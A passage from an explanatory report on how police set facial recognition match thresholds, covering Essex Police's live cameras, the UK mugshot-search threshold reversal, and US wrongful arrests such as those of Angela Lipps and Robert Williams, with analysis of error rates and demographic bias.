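| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | under 0.005% | under 0.001% |

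The two tests used the same video, so their results allow a rough conversion between the scales. Corsight at 55 recognised as many walkers as NeoFace at 0.60 with looser face detection, and produced fewer false alerts. Essex's setting is therefore closer in effect to NEC's default than to the stricter 0.64.

The rates at the higher thresholds are based on very few people. The seven false alerts at 55 involved only three walkers, and the two false alerts at 60 involved the same person.

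The laboratory judged thresholds of 55, 60 and 63 equitable. At 50 and below, false alert rates differed significantly between groups, so it used the College's rate of 1 in 1,000 to judge whether the difference would matter to the people affected. At 50 with the full list, the software wrongly flagged 2.67% of Black women, the highest rate of any group, and no white participants. The laboratory called that threshold inequitable for a list of 18,000 images, where the scaled rate for Black women would be about 1 in 375, but equitable for a list of 1,800, where it would be about 1 in 3,700.

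There is a case for this, since a large relative difference between two tiny risks may not matter much to any one passer-by. But a force can meet the criterion by shortening its watchlist, without making the errors fall more evenly. The College also based its numerical cutoff for what matters on experience it did not specify.

### Nine in ten, or one in two?

Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested the Corsight system as Essex Police used it on the street. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that, at a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, compared with the laboratory's figure of 89%.

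Several differences between the studies may help explain the gap. The laboratory's walkers passed cameras that other forces had installed, on bright summer days, and its watchlist photographs were custody-style portraits taken the same day. Essex's cameras, the February light and people blocking one another's faces may all have made recognition harder in Chelmsford. Conditions matter, since the National Physical Laboratory measured 84% on one day and 93% on another at the same threshold, but that difference is much smaller than the one between the studies. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of the Essex Centre for Data Analytics (ecda) record advice that the force should ask both teams together to explain the gap.

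The Cambridge result is probably the better guide to how many people Essex misses, and one of the force's own checks supports it. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024 produced five alerts, one of them false, the force replayed the footage at a threshold of 40. The replay flagged four more people who looked like people on the watchlist, though officers could not be certain from visual inspection. If the matches were correct, the cameras had originally caught four of at least eight people on the watchlist. This was one deployment, but it used real offenders' photographs and Essex's own cameras.

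Both studies found that the system correctly recognised Black people more often than white people. In the Cambridge study the gap was about 10 percentage points and statistically significant. In the laboratory, at a threshold of 55, the system recognised 90.8% of Black walkers and 87.6% of white walkers, a difference that was not significant. The gap between groups can't be as large when the system recognises nearly everyone. At a threshold of 40 the laboratory's gap was again 3.2 percentage points, but the variation between ethnic groups was significant because individual results were less scattered.

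Black offenders on the watchlist were more likely than others to be correctly recognised and caught. The Cambridge team suggested a threshold below 55. Wilding and Booth also report, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. Essex Police nevertheless tells the public, in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

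### How Essex kept 55

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) sets out the force's reasoning. Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, as authorising officer, also set the threshold, so he was assessing whether his own choice was fair.

Essex's acceptance tests in July 2024, shortly before regular deployments began, produced no false positives at a threshold of 45. The force considered that safe but chose 55 to reduce the chance of a mistaken stop. After receiving both studies, it consulted Professor Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Taylor advised against going below 50 without exceptional operational need. He also advised against going above 55, because the cameras would miss offenders who threaten the public. Essex could go down to 51, but Taylor thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms.

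Those figures make sense only for the 180,000-image watchlist. With that list, the false alert rate rises from 0.17% at a threshold of 55 to 0.52% at 50, so an increase of 0.23 percentage points between 55 and 51 is about right. With 18,000 images, the total rate at 50 is about 0.05%, which is less than that increase. Essex's lists average about 2,000 images, one-ninetieth of the test list, which shrinks the increase to about 0.0026 points, or 1 extra false alert per 39,000 people.

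The difference is large over the 2.59 million faces Essex had scanned. If the cameras recognised 89% of watchlisted people, about 390 such people walked past, given the 350 positive alerts. The table applies the laboratory's rates to those numbers.

| Change from 55 | Watchlisted people found | False alerts, 180,000 images | False alerts, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to 51 | about 7 more | about 5,900 more | about 66 more |
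| Raise to 60 | about 10 fewer | about 3,100 fewer | about 34 fewer |

By the same reasoning as before, someone who prefers a threshold of 55 to both alternatives must think that missing a watchlisted person is about 3 to 10 times as bad as a false alert. With the longer watchlist, the range would be about 300 to 900 times. Taylor's figures therefore made lowering the threshold appear to produce ninety times as many false alerts for each extra person found as the laboratory's own scaling rule implies for Essex. Ten false alerts for each extra person found may still be too many, but the choice is much less clear-cut than it would be at nearly 900.

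The trade-off may be closer still. The laboratory's rates predict about 49 false alerts at a threshold of 55 with Essex's lists, but the force recorded four. This may be partly because more of the people who walked past Essex's cameras were white. The laboratory saw no false alerts for white walkers at 55, and it deliberately recruited a mixed group that was 42% white, whereas the national population is about 81% white. If lowering the threshold to 51 had multiplied Essex's false alerts by the same factor as in the test, there would have been about nine, or five more false alerts for seven more people found. Four false alerts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a force with this record has reason to try a lower threshold on saved footage.

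The confusion about watchlists recurs on Essex Police's website, which gives the chance of a false alert as under 0.2% and, in the same sentence, as below 1 in 57,000. The first figure, equal to 1 in 500, approximates the laboratory's result for a watchlist of 180,000 images, and the second is the estimate for 1,800.

### The pause, the restart and the people nobody counted

Essex Police suspended its deployments on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Jennings reports that one came from a tiny image that the software should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, just above the threshold. The third came from a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so even a threshold of 75 would not have prevented it. The force raised the minimum face size for both watchlist photographs and camera images. Its later public account instead attributes the pause to the Cambridge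 findings, and Jennings also lists the pause among the responses to those findings.

Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which draws on a company announcement, reports that the first 22 deployments scanned 353,000 faces and led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false matches. However, Essex Police lists one "incorrect intervention", on a day with no incorrect alerts, but does not explain it.

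A count of zero false alerts is good for passers-by, but it doesn't show that 55 is the right threshold, because a threshold that was much too high would produce the same count. Judging the threshold also requires knowing how many people on the watchlist walked past unrecognised, and that figure is missing. While making those 173 alerts, the cameras missed about 21 people if the laboratory's 89% applies to Essex's streets, or about 168 if Cambridge's 50.7% does.

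## Why did British police raise and then lower the threshold for mugshot searches?

British police chiefs raised the threshold in autumn 2024 after learning that the software wrongly matched some groups more often than others. They restored the old threshold a month later because forces were getting far fewer leads.

British police run mugshot searches on the Police National Database. It holds about 19 million photographs taken when police detained people, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Officers search it about 25,000 times a month, using pictures of unknown people from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The company Cognitec supplies the matching software.

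### A month at the higher setting

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes an early warning of bias in the search software. When the Home office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a new version in 2022, the software returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The ministry later commissioned a fuller test from the National Physical Laboratory.

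In March 2024, the Home Office received draft results showing a possible bias, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month would be a drop from 14,000 to 3,500.

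According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once useful tactic now gave them little benefit. The council reversed its decision in October. Jones says ministers first heard about the bias that month.

The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. Wilding and Boffey revealed the reversal the following week.

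### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory searched with still photographs of 401 of the volunteers who had walked past the live cameras in 2022. Some of the photographs were custody-style portraits, and others were selfies or snapshots. The database held about 180,000 police custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

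The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914 others. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513. With photographs this good, a threshold is useful only for making a search return no one when the person isn't in the database.

The last column below shows the trade-off at each step down in the threshold, assuming half the searches are for people who are in the database.

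| Cognitec threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate | Extra false positives per extra correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | – |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | about 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | about 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | about 20 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | about 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds very few false matches. By 0.80, the search has already returned almost all the correct matches, so lowering the threshold further adds mostly false ones.

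The person at risk from a false match in a mugshot search is the stranger whose custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the search photograph. The two usually belong to the same group. The next table gives the false positive identification rate by the group of the person in the search photograph.

| Person in the search photograph | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
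| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80 the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people aged 42 and over.

Wilding and Boffey report that false positives were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women at some settings, which matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. The difference is real, but the ratio is imprecise. The laboratory gives a standard error of 0.1% for white women, as large as the rate itself, which is what one would expect if a single volunteer accounted for all of the group's false positives. False positives for one more white woman might have halved the ratio.

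At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers, compared with 91% of the white ones and 98% of the Asian ones. A missed match does little harm to the person in the photograph, but if that person is an offender, it may leave them free to harm someone else.

### Why the relative gap widens

Because of how the scores were distributed, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 71.6% to 9.9% but increased the ratio of their rate to white women's from about 5 to about 100.

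The highest score given to a stranger in each search can be modelled as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on 0.73 for searches with Black women's photographs and 0.65 for searches with white women's. These numbers are a rough fit to the table. A threshold of 0.70 is just below the first centre and one standard deviation above the second, so about 73% of searches in the first group and 16% in the second would produce a false positive. A threshold of 0.80 is 1.4 standard deviations above the first centre and 3 above the second, which would lower the rates to about 8% and 0.13%, a ratio of about 60. The ratio grows because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster further from the centre, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of false positives from the group whose curve is centred lower.

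Meanwhile, the absolute gap between the groups shrinks from 57 percentage points to 8 in this model. This gap is a better measure of harm than the ratio because it counts the extra searches that put a stranger under suspicion. Judging the software by the ratio alone would favour a threshold of 0.70, where the groups look more alike because so many searches go wrong in every group.

The laboratory also estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. About 17% of the search photographs would then show Black or Asian people. With no threshold, Black and Asian people would make up 37% of the wrong candidates ranked first, and a threshold of 0.70 would raise that share to 56%. But at 0.70 only 13% of searches for people not in the database would return anyone, so the number of Black and Asian people wrongly ranked first would fall from 37 to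 about 7 per 100 such searches. Unlike the test database, the real one is not split evenly between groups, so the true shares will differ.

### Were the lost leads real?

Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold is now in use. According to the Home Office's summary, the software returned the true match in "over 99%" of searches at the operational setting. The laboratory's table suggests that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, but this is an inference and doesn't show how high the temporary threshold was.

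*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports, citing police inspectors, that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. This figure is consistent with a low threshold, but changes in the photographs or the database could also have raised it.

If the software performed as well on street images as on the test images, nearly all the lost leads were false. At every threshold in the first table, it found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database. Only 14 searches in 100 returned anyone at the higher police threshold, so at that detection rate, at most about 15 suspects in 100 could have been in the database. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches in the tests, which would be roughly one of those 15. The other 41 searches that stopped returning anyone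 would have been returning only strangers.

This is more plausible because the real database holds about a hundred times as many photographs as the test database. If the software repeats the same comparison for each photograph, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19%, and 2.7% would become about 94%. These figures are rough, since the mix of people differs and Cognitec's software may adjust for database size, but a threshold that produces few false positives in the laboratory could produce many more in use.

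Forces could reply that the test images were much better than the ones police often use. The laboratory's volunteers had their eyes open and their faces in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A doorbell-camera image of a burglar may score well below 0.80 even against the correct custody photograph. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold to account for this. Inspectors later found officers searching with blurred pictures, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

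The 14% figure gives this reply some support. Many offenders have been arrested before, so 15% seems low for the share of people police search for who have a custody photograph. If the true share is much higher, the software must have been missing most of the people with photographs at the higher threshold, and the laboratory's rates don't apply to street images.

The table shows two invented cases that both produce the reported fall from 56% to 14%.

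| Per 100 searches | Clear images, few suspects in the database | Poor images, many suspects in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects with a photograph in the database | 15 | 60 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 15 | 48 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 8 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
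| **Correct matches lost by raising it** | **1** | **34** |
| **False positives avoided by raising it** | **41** | **8** |

Going back to the lower threshold makes sense in the first case only if one thinks a missed suspect is at least 41 times as bad as a false positive, but in the second case it makes sense even if one thinks a missed suspect is only a quarter as bad. Whether the chiefs' decision was reckless or sensible therefore depends on which case is closer to the truth, and the 56% and 14% figures are not enough to determine that.

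Bad photographs in the database complicate the forces' argument. Computer Weekly reports that a review found a sizeable portion of Police Scotland's custody images were not searchable in the national database, because a software fault had saved them too small and compression had made them worse. Police cannot find those people by searching at any threshold, and lowering it only returns other people instead.

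Police could settle much of this with street images from old cases in which they later identified the suspect by fingerprints, DNA or other evidence that didn't depend on a face match. They would run each image against the full national database at both thresholds, once with the suspect's custody photographs included and once with them removed. Searches with the photographs included would give the true positive rate on real images, and searches without them would give the false positive rate. Police could break down both rates by group and by image quality. Solved cases may have clearer pictures than unsolved ones, so the results would probably overstate the software's accuracy somewhat.

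To find out whether the lost leads were useful, forces could repeat the searches from September and October 2024 and check how many of the candidates who scored between the two thresholds turned out to be the suspect. They would also need to estimate how many searches were for people in the database at all. Without this information, the forces' complaint about fewer leads is weak evidence, because they can't tell when a search returns a lead whether it will help solve the case.

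The chiefs could also have set different thresholds for different searches. If poor images were the problem, they could have kept the higher threshold for clear photographs and lowered it only for blurred ones. They could also have reserved the lower threshold for serious crimes.

### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained user must compare the faces, an investigating officer must check the result again, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. After the test, police reissued training and guidance to remind users of these checks. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some officers had acted on matches without enough checking.

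As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents. But Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold really is around 0.80, those circumstances include searches for Black women. In the test, when the woman was not in the database, about one in ten of these searches returned someone else at a threshold of 0.80, and more than one in three did at 0.75.

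The Home Office's defence is also in tension with the forces' complaint. The figure of over 99% comes from clear photographs. If it holds for real searches, police would have lost very few true matches by raising the threshold within the tested range, and the forces had little reason to object. If the system does much worse on real images, the forces may have been right to object, but then the Home Office can't use the 99% figure to show how well the system works on those images.

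Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The campaign group Liberty (2025) said it was "deeply troubling" that police kept using a system they knew was biased.

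"Convenience" is a slightly unfair word if the lost leads included real offenders, because the offenders' victims have rights too. But the forces themselves claimed that the leads mattered, and they had the case records to check. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote record a fall in the number of possible matches, which measures how much the software returns, not how often it is right.

### The replacement

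The Home Office has bought new software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. In that test, the right person never scored below 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those values would have found every right person without any false matches.

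The differences between groups are smaller than Cognitec's even when the threshold is too low. At a threshold of 2,212, the overall false positive rate was 2.0%, close to Cognitec's 2.7% at 0.80. But the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, compared with Cognitec's 9.9% and 0.1%. The laboratory did not find the group differences at 2,212 statistically significant. Better software can therefore remove much of a gap that police had tried to manage with the threshold.

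Setting the threshold too high reintroduces a gap between groups, this time in missed matches. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 95% of people overall but only 90% of Black women.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) called the new software "highly accurate and without bias". The test supports that claim for clear photographs, a database of 180,000 images and a threshold inside the right range. Blurred images or a database a hundred times larger could narrow the gap between the scores of right and wrong matches. There were no false positives in 3,914 searches, but even if every search was independent, the true rate could still be nearly 0.08%. On a database of 19 million, that could mean a false positive in about 8% of searches for people who aren't in it.

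The Home Office originally planned to test the software in operation in early 2026 and, according to Wilding and Boffey, expected to have it running that year. It now says forces can start rolling it out in 2027.

The ministry's separate *Summary* (Home Office, 2025) of the Idemia test says that the recommended threshold settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that police can then consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain of too few leads, police chiefs could lower the new threshold as they did the last one.

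## What happens when police search faces with a low threshold or none?

A face search with a low threshold or none nearly always returns somebody, even if the person police want is not in the database. Detectives then have to notice when every candidate is wrong. In the United States, police have arrested at least 15 people after failing to notice. A stricter threshold might have protected some of them, but in the best-documented cases a few basic checks would also have prevented the arrests.

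### A list that is never empty

NIST calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and a search with a higher threshold "identification". Grother gives an example in which the eight best candidates score from 3.142 down to 0.016. The reviewer would see only the top candidate if the threshold were 3.0, but sees all eight when there is no threshold, because the list has room for eight.

If the person sought isn't in the database, all eight are wrong, however good the software is.

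Suppose a force runs 100 searches that each return eight candidates, and that 40 of the people searched for have one photograph in the database and the other 60 have none. Even if the software lists the right person in all 40 searches where it can, only 40 of the 800 candidates are correct, a precision of 5%. Reviewers must pick the right face in those 40 searches and reject every candidate in the other 60. If they get all 40 right but reject only 45 of the 60 lists with no correct match, they will pass 15 innocent people to detectives, and more than a quarter of the force's leads will be wrong.

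The charts in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) show how often the right person is missing from lists of 1 to 50 candidates, a measure that a longer list can only improve. They give no false positive rate for searches without a threshold, because it would always be 100%. They also don't measure errors by the people who review the lists. Gerchick and Cagle (2024), in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, write that police sometimes set systems to return hundreds of candidates, and that a reviewer may then choose a false match over the true one.

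### How Amazon's default could become police policy

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's cloud image-analysis service, to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU kept the default face-matching threshold of 80%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* reports that the software wrongly matched 28 members.

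That is about 5% of the 535 members. If none of them was in the database and every comparison was equally likely to go wrong, about one in 465,000 pairs of strangers scored above 80%. At that rate, about 88% of searches of a million photographs would return at least one stranger.

Amazon replied that an 80% threshold was fine for pictures of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that it told police to use at least 95%. It repeated the test at a higher threshold on 30 times as many faces and reported no misidentifications. At the default setting, about 80% of searches of a database that size would produce false matches, according to the calculation above, so Amazon was right that the threshold made a large difference. But its test measured only false matches, and raising the threshold also makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for.

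The ACLU's test still showed the results a customer would get by leaving the default threshold in place. A police force that did so could end up with a threshold suited to identifying hot dogs as its policy, without anyone there having chosen it.

Amazon's advice also kept changing. *About-Face*, an analysis by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the changes over about ten months.

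| Occasion | Amazon's position on police searches |
|---|---|
| Blog post with a police customer | Example uses 85% |
| First reply to the ACLU | At least 95% |
| Blog post the same day | At least 99%, plus human review |
| Reply to an MIT study of bias | 99% |
| Reply to a report about a police customer | Defends searches with no minimum |
| Policy guidelines | 99% for identification or where civil liberties are at risk |

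The customer in the fifth row was the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Its system returned the five best matches however low they scored, and Amazon had helped design how officers used it. An Amazon manager defended the practice by saying that people reviewed every lead. A spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". That trade can be defended, but Amazon had been telling the public that police needed both human review and a 99% threshold.

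In June 2020 Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face matching for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

### Delhi's 80%

Delhi Police reportedly treat 80% similarity as a positive match, according to their replies to right-to-information requests. Amazon's old default was also 80%, but scores from different products aren't comparable, so Delhi's setting isn't necessarily as loose.

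The bigger problem is that police reportedly treat any score above 80% as a positive identification. A force can defend a low threshold for choosing which faces a reviewer should look at. But as with Dillon's 93%, the score can't settle who someone is without the product's false match rate and the size of the database. If a search returned five strangers who scored above 80%, all five would count as positive.

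### How many wrongful arrests?

The ACLU keeps the main US count of wrongful arrests linked to police face searches. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* names 14 people police arrested between 2019 and 2025, most of them Black. In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida put the number at 15.

Another case drew attention in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over an arrest for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio is not among the 14 people Yu and Wessler name, so his may be the fifteenth case or a sixteenth.

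The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that a face search led police to them. The fourteenth person on the list, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021, but the ACLU published her case only in 2026. The ACLU says that Maryland police hid the face search from the court when they applied for a warrant. New York's police dispute that they have made any false arrests from face matches. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that public defenders there know of a man held for a month in 2022 before his case was dismissed.

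A Washington Post investigation had counted eight known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The count has nearly doubled since, but some of the added arrests are years old, so the increase doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. The count also doesn't give an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests in their first five years of using face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, but nobody has checked how many were mistaken.

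### Angela Lipps and the photograph on the fake ID

In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, outside her Tennessee home while she was babysitting. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank fraud. According to her lawsuit, she had never been to North Dakota (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026).

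The lead came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), they ran a face search on the photograph from a suspect's fake ID. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman who used the ID.

Someone who carries a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. If the forgers used a photo of Lipps, the match was correct and no threshold would have protected her, but a higher threshold might have if the photo showed someone else.

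The size of the database could also have mattered. West Fargo's police use Clearview AI, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Clearview says it has more than 70 billion face images from the internet. Even if only one comparison in a billion produced a false match, searching that many images would produce about 70 false matches.

A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driver's licence and social media photos, and asked for a warrant. According to the lawsuit, the woman in the video had a different build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo's detectives had the same match but decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone. The software and its threshold were the same for both forces, but Fargo's police required less evidence before acting.

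Lipps spent nearly six months in custody. She was first held in Tennessee while the authorities dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, and then in North Dakota because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. By then she had lost her home and her car.

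Fargo's police chief said the case could have ended sooner if the county jail had told the department that Lipps was there. But Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that six Fargo detectives had received an email about her arrest in July.

KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports that when Fargo police finally searched with the surveillance photos, other people came to their attention. The department then issued five temporary rules, listed in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Among other things, the rules require a commander to approve each search and limit detectives to state or federal systems, but none sets a match threshold.

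Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that Fargo has admitted errors but denies the lawsuit's allegations and has asked a federal court to dismiss it. The city's interim police chief told A&E that charges "may be re-filed" if further investigation supports them.

### Robert Williams and the blurry still

The first publicly reported US case began with the theft of five watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Detroit police took a blurry still from the shop's video and asked the state police to run a face search on it, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The search returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours.

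King explains in *Expert Report of Dr. Michael C King* (2024), written for Williams's lawsuit, that a search with a low threshold or none returns people whose faces resemble the one in the picture and isn't expected to identify anyone. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit police treated the resemblance as an identification and produced no other evidence. They later called their own work "shoddy".

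A strict threshold might have kept Williams off the list, but it is unreliable with a picture this bad. Blur often lowers the right person's score, but Grother's slides show that very low-resolution images can also produce high scores between strangers. Hoodline's *AI Mix-Up in Jacksonville Beach Slaps Pinellas Sheriff With Wrong Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Robert Dillon's 93% score came from low-resolution surveillance images. To guard against such matches, police have to reject bad images before searching, as well as set a threshold.

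### How much of this did the match setting cause?

A wrongful arrest requires several failures in a row. If a force runs *N* searches for people who aren't in the database, the expected number of wrongful arrests is

$$W = N \times F \times r \times i$$

where *F* is the false positive identification rate, *r* is the chance that a reviewer passes on someone from a list of wrong people, and *i* is the chance that investigators then arrest that person without finding the mistake. With no threshold, *F* is 1. If *r* is 25% and *i* is 2%, then 1,000 such searches lead to 5 wrongful arrests.

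A threshold that cut *F* to 10% would reduce this to 0.5 if nothing else changed. But the strangers who still passed it would look more like the suspect, so reviewers and witnesses would reject fewer of them. If *r* doubled to 50%, the figure would be 1. The threshold would still prevent most of the wrongful arrests, but fewer than if *r* had stayed the same.

Better investigation can achieve as much. Yu and Wessler describe four people, including Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, who were arrested for crimes committed far from their homes. Police apparently never checked where any of the four had been. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. New York police arrested a man who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Checking a person's whereabouts and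 appearance would catch many false matches at any threshold and would rarely clear a guilty person.

### The case for a low threshold

In 2018 a gunman attacked the Capital Gazette newspaper in Annapolis, Maryland, and the man police detained wouldn't give his name. Officers searched the state's database with his photo and quickly identified him. Grother told Route Fifty that investigators in such a case can set "a threshold pretty much of zero" because they have time to look through the candidates. Agencies need a high threshold when there are too many searches for their staff to review.

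The case for a low threshold, or none, is stronger when the pictures are bad. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of the images in one set of tests, the right person often ranked first but scored too low to stand out from the false matches. A strict threshold would have excluded the right person along with the false matches. Strict thresholds also make it easier for offenders to avoid a match by changing their appearance.

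The decision rule supports looking at weak candidates when the crime is serious. If wasting a few minutes on the wrong face is a hundredth as bad as missing a murderer, a detective should look at anyone with about a 1% chance of being the right person. But that calculation justifies only looking, because an arrest does far more harm to an innocent person, and that harm also grows with the seriousness of the charge. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for a brutal assault he didn't commit, after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

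The Capital Gazette search was also unusually safe. Police already had the man in custody and could check each candidate against him, so a wrong match was unlikely to lead them to arrest anyone else. They don't have that safeguard when they search for an unknown thief. The argument from serious crime also gives little support to the searches in the Lipps, Osorio and two Williams cases, which involved bank fraud, a cheque and some watches.

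### Detroit's rules

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The settlement bars police from arresting anyone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. Before holding a lineup, police need "independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to a crime" besides the match, according to Biometric Update's *Michigan to adopt strongest laws in the US*. Indiana has since enacted a similar protection.

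The lineup rule matters because a witness's choice may add very little evidence to a face match. Both the software and the witness pick people who look like the offender. At least seven of the known wrongful arrests involved a lineup of this kind.

Suppose a suspect has a 20% chance of being guilty before the lineup, and the witness would pick the real offender 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 67%. But if the suspect is a lookalike whom software chose from millions of faces, the witness might pick them 60% of the time even if they were innocent. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt only to 25%. A detective who treats the lineup as independent confirmation of the software's match will be far too confident that the suspect is guilty.

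By June 2020 Detroit had already limited face searches to violent crimes, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. That limit didn't protect Woodruff in 2023, because carjacking is a violent crime. The settlement instead restricts what police can do with a match, so they can still use weak matches as leads.

Such a rule works only if officers follow it. Under Florence's police policy, a face match was already only a lead, but Osorio's lawsuit alleges that the detective relied on one anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective could therefore be personally liable, which gives other officers a stronger reason to look for corroboration.

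Detroit's police now rarely use facial recognition. They requested 115 searches in 2020, and 60% returned a possible match. In the latest year BridgeDetroit reports, they ran nine, all for Black men, and one produced a lead. Running fewer searches probably reduced the risk of wrongful arrests, but the figures don't show how many offenders the police missed as a result.

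## How do welfare agencies decide whom to flag for fraud or debt?

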